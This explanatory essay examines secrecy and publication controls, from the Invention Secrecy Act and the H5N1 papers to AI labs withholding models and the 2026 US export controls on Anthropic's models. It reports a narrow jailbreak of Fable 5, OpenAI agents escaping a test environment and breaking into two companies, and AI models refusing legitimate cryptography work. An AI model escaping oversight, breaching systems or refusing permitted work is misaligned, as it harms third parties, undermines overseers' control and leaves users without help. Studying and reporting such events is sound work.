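Congress extended the wartime program into peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law used to silence George Davida in 1978. Patent Office staff screen each new application against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defense agency or another interested department. If that agency decides disclosure would harm national security, the office seals the application. The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, must keep quiet or risk prison and the loss of the patent.

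An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly by declaring that the national interest still requires it. The invention's owner may ask for the order to be removed and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, thinks such requests are unlikely to succeed, since inventors may not know why officials chose their application. The list of sensitive subjects is secret. The last readable version, from 1971, includes solar generators and inflatable boats.

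The mildest secrecy orders forbid only export, while the strictest classify the invention and require secure storage. Owners can claim compensation but seldom get much. In 2015 two inventors who had sued the Air Force settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The Patent Office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before, according to the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received 25 of the new orders in 2023 and none in 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, which is plausible but less well documented.

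*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban some AI research, cites the Act as a precedent. The precedent is narrow because a secrecy order applies only to an invention in a patent application. An AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret or posts it online never submits it for review. Nestor points out that American patent law also lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply, and by then a secrecy order may have nothing left to protect.

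### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. Both groups wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

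That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both groups to remove their methods and other key details. The board feared that someone might use them to make a weapon, or that the virus might escape from a laboratory copying the work. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* describes a plan under which only selected scientists would have received the full papers. The request had no legal force, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

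In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments so that governments and the public could discuss them, but the pause lasted a year.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. NIH explained that members had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the virus, and security information, and had concluded that the findings could directly help people who monitor flu. The reversal suggests that the board had asked for cuts in December before it understood the papers well, though it doesn't prove that the request was a mistake, because the texts and the evidence had both changed.

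Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in early May. Fouchier's took until June, because the Dutch government had stepped in.

### Does a scientific paper need an export license?

European rules require a license to export certain dual-use goods and know-how, including some knowledge about dangerous viruses. The American dispute took the Dutch government by surprise, and officials saw the license as their only tool, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. They told Fouchier that he needed a license before he could send his revised manuscript to *Science*, which is based in Washington.

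Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a license. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier then applied under protest and received the license on April 27, 2012. Erasmus still went to court to challenge the license requirement in principle.

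On September 20, 2013, the District Court of North Holland sided with the government, accepting that Fouchier had needed a license to publish his H5N1 findings even though the rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. The ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a license, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

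An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. (The UN slides date the decision to June 22, but Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives July 15.) The judges held that Erasmus had no case left to argue, because Fouchier had applied for and received a license, and that the lower court should never have heard the dispute. They did not decide whether a paper is an export. A scientist who obeyed the rule therefore could not get a ruling on whether it was lawful, and the surest way to get one would have been to publish without a license and risk prison.

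### American rules up to 2026

The day before the board announced its reversal, the US government issued a policy for reviewing the dual-use biology it funded. The rules have changed repeatedly since then. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. People call such work "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

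In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The White House missed its own deadline that summer. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The policy finally appeared on July 28, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function work and for research in "countries of concern", and limits on research in countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies had 90 days, until October 26, to set up an independent review body and 120 days, until November 25, to publish guidance. NIH said projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

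Earlier policies relied on a list of germs. The new one covers experiments based on what they could lead to, as *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains. Like the purpose rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this covers things nobody has thought of yet, but researchers find it harder to tell in advance what it forbids. Even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that its vague wording will add to the confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

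### Which costs anyone has measured

Of the harms attributed to restriction, the loss of follow-on work has the best evidence. Gross and de Rassenfosse studied different periods, with different methods and comparison groups, and both found fewer later inventions. But their percentages describe patents and may not apply to AI. Inventors in the 1940s lost part of a generation of follow-on work to a delay of two or three years, while the same delay in AI would last longer than several generations of models.

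Nobody seems to have measured how many errors go unfound because of secrecy, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the count would have to include mistakes that are still hidden. The evidence consists of individual cases, such as the flaw Matt Blaze found in the Clipper chip. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes more generally that, in computer security, companies long warned that openness would ruin them by exposing trade secrets, yet openness spread and the industry did well. This is evidence against the companies' warning, but it doesn't show how many errors secrecy leaves unfound.

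The best measurement of the harm from excluding foreign researchers comes from World War I and its aftermath, when fighting and then a boycott cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose method of tracking new words Gross adapted, found that scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research then published fewer papers in leading journals. That break was far more complete than the new American limits on foreign biology, so the limits should do less damage, though how much less is unknown.

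People also hold back more than any rule requires. The flu researchers' pause lasted about ten months longer than the 60 days they had announced. Some of the firms Gross studied still avoided sensitive fields in the late 1950s, although this may partly reflect the 1951 Act. Companies can build the same caution into software, as when AI models refuse to help cryptographers with legitimate work. These examples show that overcaution happens, but in none of them can we cleanly separate it from sensible restraint.

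Finally, restriction concentrates knowledge among insiders. Gross came close to measuring this, finding that secrecy hurt small firms without government contracts most and did little harm to contractors and large firms. The plan to give only selected scientists the full flu papers would have created a similar divide among researchers. If AI follows the pattern, secrecy rules will harm the largest companies least and may even benefit them.

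### When the cost is worth paying

None of this shows that the restrictions were wrong. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director defends the new ban, arguing that such experiments can endanger American lives. Preventing a pandemic would be well worth the loss of some papers.

The argument can be put as a sum. A restriction pays if the harm of a catastrophe, multiplied by the reduction in its yearly probability, exceeds the restriction's yearly cost. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a ban costs $100 million a year in lost research. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than:

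$100 million ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 100,000

Nobody can measure a change that small, so the people who decide have to rely on judgment. For flu, they can't even be sure whether the change is an increase or a decrease. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, a ban lowers the risk from laboratories and terrorists but raises the damage from natural pandemics, and the second effect could be larger.

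Nobody is known to have used the flu papers in an attack since 2012, but that also proves little about the risk of publishing them. If publication had created a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack each year, the chance of 14 years without one would still be about 99 percent.

Better evidence would show what a restriction kept from a particular rival, and for how long. The graphite measurement that Columbia withheld in 1940 is persuasive because historians know how German physicists fared without it. Patent officials could collect similar evidence today, because they see when a second inventor independently applies to patent something they have already sealed. They could use those applications to estimate how long it usually takes someone else to come up with a sealed invention. If it usually took ten years, the losses that Gross and de Rassenfosse found might be justified, but if it took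 six months, secrecy orders would mostly be holding back the people who obey them.

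## AI developers' own decisions to publish or withhold, 2019 to 2026

AI developers began to withhold their work years before any government required it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and said it would not release it in full. Since then the leading American laboratories have also stopped publishing many of the methods behind their best models. Officials who want AI research kept secret would therefore be taking over a practice that companies already follow for their own reasons.

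### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could write a page or more of coherent text, though it usually needed a few attempts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. The company published a much smaller version of the model and a paper describing GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

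OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It used a staged release, publishing four sizes of the model over the next nine months, from 124 million weights in February to 1.5 billion in November. Outside partners studied the larger versions before the public could download them.

Outsiders replicated the model within about six months, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he later changed his mind. Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stress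 that the students had no experience with language models. Google donated the computing, and the work was cheap partly because the students could adapt the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and its own detector caught only about 95 percent of the model's text. But in a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest version, which anyone could already download.

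The delay gave researchers time for these studies, but nobody has shown that it prevented any harm. It couldn't have lasted long anyway. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's performance on a set of standard tests with about three hours of training, which cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Safety or business?

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 successor to GPT-2, and instead let approved customers use the model through a controlled service. Shevlane writes that the company did this both for commercial reasons and because it feared mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI went further in March 2023, when it left GPT-4's size, design, training data, hardware and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

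Google DeepMind, which had traditionally published much of its research openly, also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory had tightened its internal reviews and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Companies rarely have only one motive, and their explanations are weak evidence because safety sounds better than profit. Who loses access is better evidence. A company worried about criminals would keep a dangerous ability from the public but could still describe its methods to other scientists, while one worried about rivals would hide the methods and sell the ability to anyone.

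OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model mostly fits a concern about misuse, since the company published the paper and had no product to protect at the time. Commercial interest explains the secrecy around GPT-4 much better, because anyone could pay to use the model and a fraudster did not need to know how many weights it had. The reported DeepMind rule also looks commercial, since it singled out papers by their strategic value rather than the harm they might do.

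Hiding methods may also improve safety, since publishing them could help less careful developers build powerful models sooner. But a company that hid methods for this reason would withhold the same papers as one that only wanted to stay ahead, so outsiders cannot infer its motive from the papers it withholds. The sacrifices a company makes are better evidence of its motive, and the most instructive case is from 2026.

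### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

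Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The company promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic treated the flaws separately from the model. It published technical details of those for which programmers had already issued a repair. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal its contents. Once a repair is out, Anthropic can publish the text, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company knew of the flaw in April.

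Anthropic gave better evidence of a safety motive than OpenAI had with GPT-4, because it turned away paying customers for its strongest model. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Anthropic also benefited commercially. The announcement was effective advertising, and limiting access gave rivals less chance to study the model. The free use also introduced large companies to a product that would later cost them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have sold the model more widely.

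In a later update, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. Such safeguards are difficult because the same request can come from someone repairing a program or someone attacking it. The restriction still loosened as safeguards and newer models arrived. By June the company was offering Mythos 5, one of the two models that then went offline because of US export controls. In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals whose work its ordinary filters would block.

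### When publication helps attackers more

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker privately before publishing a flaw. Its critics answered that secrecy is a poor defense and that defenders need to study an attack. One of the Brown students pointed out that programmers often get a delay of only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe how the reasoning of Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, changed. He first criticized OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

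Shevlane and Dafoe reply that what holds for software flaws may not hold for AI. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether each group could use it. They also ask whether a remedy exists, how many more people would work on one if the knowledge were published, and how hard the remedy would be to distribute.

The proposed remedy for machine-written text was automatic detection. Researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to train a detector on its output. But when they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to catch. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same. Most writing is honest, so false alarms are also a problem, as they were for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy, while the methods of 2019 reached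 the low to mid-90s.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that the main defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers. These companies may well make the same discoveries themselves, so they gain less from publication than a small group of criminals would.

Their questions have different answers for a software flaw and for the model that found it. Publishing a repaired flaw mostly helps defenders. Releasing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would give both attackers and defenders a steady supply of unrepaired flaws, but defenders would have to fix every program, including those whose owners rarely install updates. The sensible course is then to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts.

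### Access without the weights

Structured access, in which people use a model through the developer's servers, is a middle course between release and secrecy. Shevlane distinguishes controls on how people use the model from controls that stop them from modifying or copying it. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3, such as picking out keywords, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Scientists could also study a model this way by sending the developer a program that examines its inner workings. The developer would run the program and return the results without handing over the weights.

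The arrangement works only if the weights don't leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to release the weights later. They leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Many people object that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane answers that people who download a model can use it freely but have no say over how others use it. Shevlane also argues that making a technology widely available doesn't always help the weak. Even if everyone can buy handcuffs, the police still make the arrests. Similarly, an employee with access to AI surveillance tools can't use them to monitor the boss. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

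This is a good answer to the claim that open models automatically spread power, but power is still concentrated. A government that sets the rules can also cut off people's access, as foreign customers of Anthropic found in June 2026.

### The marginal risk test

Supporters of open-weight models often complain that critics blame the models for dangers that already existed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose testing this by assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is how much the model increases deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little marginal risk if a search engine provides equally good instructions.

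The test has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024):

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defenses that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, biological weapons and hacking. Most of the studies had not clearly measured the extra risk. Many had skipped steps, so each side was answering a different part of the question, which helps explain why researchers kept disagreeing. The missing evidence doesn't show that open models are safe, and Kapoor and colleagues asked for more measurement.

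They also consider the drawbacks of a restriction. Scientists need the weights for some research on how models work and fail, and they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once its developer has retired it. Open models also reduce the risk of people all relying on the same few systems, where a single flaw could affect everyone. But the weights alone aren't enough for some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, which also requires the training data.

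In 2024 they thought the marginal risk was low for AI that finds software flaws, because earlier automated tools had not given attackers a lasting advantage. That example is now out of date, because a model that finds flaws missed by decades of human review adds much more than those tools did. They expected the answers to change as models improved, and this example is a reason to repeat the test for each new generation.

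A deeper problem with the marginal test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. In the Cornell credibility scores for GPT-2, the step from the medium model to the next size added 0.65 points, and the step from there to the full model added only 0.19. That small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, but it was small because OpenAI had released the previous size three months earlier. A long series of releases could each pass the test and together add a large risk.

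Shevlane and Dafoe's rule of deciding as if for the whole field avoids this problem. Under the marginal test, there would still be a strong case against the first open release of a dangerous new ability, because there would be nothing similar to compare it with.

### How far behind are open models?

Chinese developers led the open-weight field in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley that July when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models.

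Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models by counting the months from when a closed model first reaches a given test score to when an open-weight model does. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Chinese developers could come within "a few months" of the American frontier.

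These figures probably overstate how well the open models compare. They usually cover only models the public can use, while companies may hold stronger ones, as Anthropic did when its partners tested Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. They also average over many skills. Hacking tests are a better guide to how long a defender's head start will last, and on the simulated company network Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest closed models.

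Withholding weights doesn't reliably contain a model's abilities, which shortens the lag. Through distillation, a developer can copy part of a model by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the replies. In his statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei says that this takes far less computing than training from scratch and lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow, though not better than the American originals. His company stands to gain from a crackdown, but the mechanism is real, and Shevlane listed model copying as a threat to structured access in 2022. A developer can limit how many questions each customer asks, but someone with many accounts can get around the limit. The surest protection is to let very few people use the model, which also gives up most of the benefits of access.

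### The open-weights letter

Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington, where some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the original signers, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) shows that more than 270 had signed by August 3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off limits on open models, a reasonable worry after what had happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 the month before.

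The signers argue that open models lower costs, give customers control over their own data and prevent a few companies from dominating AI. They admit that nobody can recall released weights or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that many outside testers will find faults a single company would miss. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want lawmakers to target only its unlawful uses.

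OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only leading American laboratory that had declined. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that all three companies still depend on selling access to closed models. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since the letter didn't oblige them to release anything. Nvidia also had an obvious interest, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips.

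Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning their use by American businesses would mainly protect American AI companies from competition and would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would have helped his own company, which makes his argument against it more credible. He proposed strict controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

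Amodei disagreed with the signers mainly over who benefits from openness. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, above all in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a vaccination campaign takes years. The signers have a stronger case on software, because repairs are fast. Neither side offered measurements, and Amodei said tests before release should settle the question.

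He seems right that such a ban would do little for security, though it could serve the separate aim of reducing American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, which had signed the letter, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would also set an awful precedent.

### Pacing the Frontier

Four days after the first letter, employees of the leading AI companies published another, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

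*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signers. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers put the signers at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress.

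In 1939 Szilard asked physicists to withhold their fission results, and Joliot refused, partly because he doubted that everyone would comply. The 2026 signers had the same worry, but they turned to governments, writing that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

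Critics attacked the letter from opposite directions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought it far too mild about that danger. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the two July letters lead to the same outcome, in which AI spreads through society while a few companies own the strongest systems and help write the rules. He has a point, at least about publication, because a company could endorse both letters, as OpenAI did, and still keep its best models and methods to itself.

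The two letters also conflict in practice. If the leading companies slowed down together while open-weight developers carried on, those developers would soon close a gap of a few months, and the world's strongest models might then be ones that nobody could recall. Developers who distill the leaders' models would have less to copy once the leaders stopped improving, which makes this a little less likely. But they could still do their own research, so an agreement to slow down would have to include the Chinese companies that publish their weights.

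## June 2026: export controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US government overruled an AI developer's decision to release a model. It used export controls, which the Commerce Department had never applied to people using a model over the internet. The department's authority to do this is doubtful, but the order worked within hours and changed how American companies release their strongest models.

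### How export rules treat software and knowledge

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for dual-use products. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, make or use a product. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending any of these abroad is an export. Sharing technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States also counts, under the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt from the deemed-export rule, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

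The rules don't cover most of what is already public. Technology and software are exempt once anyone can get them and pass them on, for example from a library or a public website (*§ 734.7 Published*, in eCFR, the government's online regulations). Authors may also send a paper to a foreign journal. The results of fundamental research are exempt if the researcher intends to publish them (Code of Federal Regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, 2023). Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as a remnant of the 1990s rules, and so do files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

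BIS normally issues rules that bind everyone. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for something the general rules allow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The government does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with a public rule.

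### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control model weights with a general rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Developers would have needed a license to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have denied applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

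The rule covered only closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would also have been free to export. The exemption made sense because there is little point in denying foreigners a model no better than one they can download. But the rule did not restrict the publication of weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse, and developers of open-weight models could loosen the rule by publishing larger models.

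On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* says the rule would have been the first export control on model weights. Officials told enforcement staff to ignore it, but its text stayed in the regulations until officials published a formal notice, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*.

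### The voluntary order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the flaws it had found. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose with officials. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

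The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump could hardly have imposed one, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it. The article adds that nobody had defined a trusted partner or limited how long the partners' exclusive access could last, so a model might never reach the public. It cites press reports that officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30 to satisfy the industry.

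On July 9, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the problem that a company can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Commerce had already shown what might happen to a company that did not cooperate.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

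Amazon then warned the government that someone could get around the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, later said that the company refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

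Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but offered no evidence for it, so reports of his reasons seem to conflict. Reuters wrote that he feared the models could reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A Bloomberg report, reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

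Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no quick way to tell which of them were foreign nationals. It could not rely on their location, because the ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Boston. The company therefore shut down both models for everyone, including the organizations using Mythos 5 to repair software.

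### What had gone wrong with Fable 5?

Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company understood the complaint to be about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

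Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch attackers who got through. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a new model.

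The administration gave a different account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the warning. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

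Outsiders can't settle this, because the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic's account is more specific, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, though many of them probably wanted the models back for their own work. The most damaging fact for the government is that its own staff had reportedly approved the release days earlier, but officials may have learned something from the jailbreak that their earlier tests missed.

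### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On June 26 Lutnick sent a letter letting the company provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list. Foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organizations could also have access. The listed organizations were American and operated or defended critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

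He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them without waiting for a complaint
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick said he could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. None of these conditions describes a specific fix for the jailbreak, and Axios had found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. The government instead obtained a broader promise, which covers all successors to the two models it had restricted.

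On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch". *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports calls in Canada and the European Union for AI systems of their own.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Early accounts of the legal basis differ mainly because few people had seen the letter. On June 15 Just Security suggested that Lutnick had probably used his power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, which BIS often cites in such letters. Reuters saw a copy the same day, and it pointed elsewhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited:

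- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

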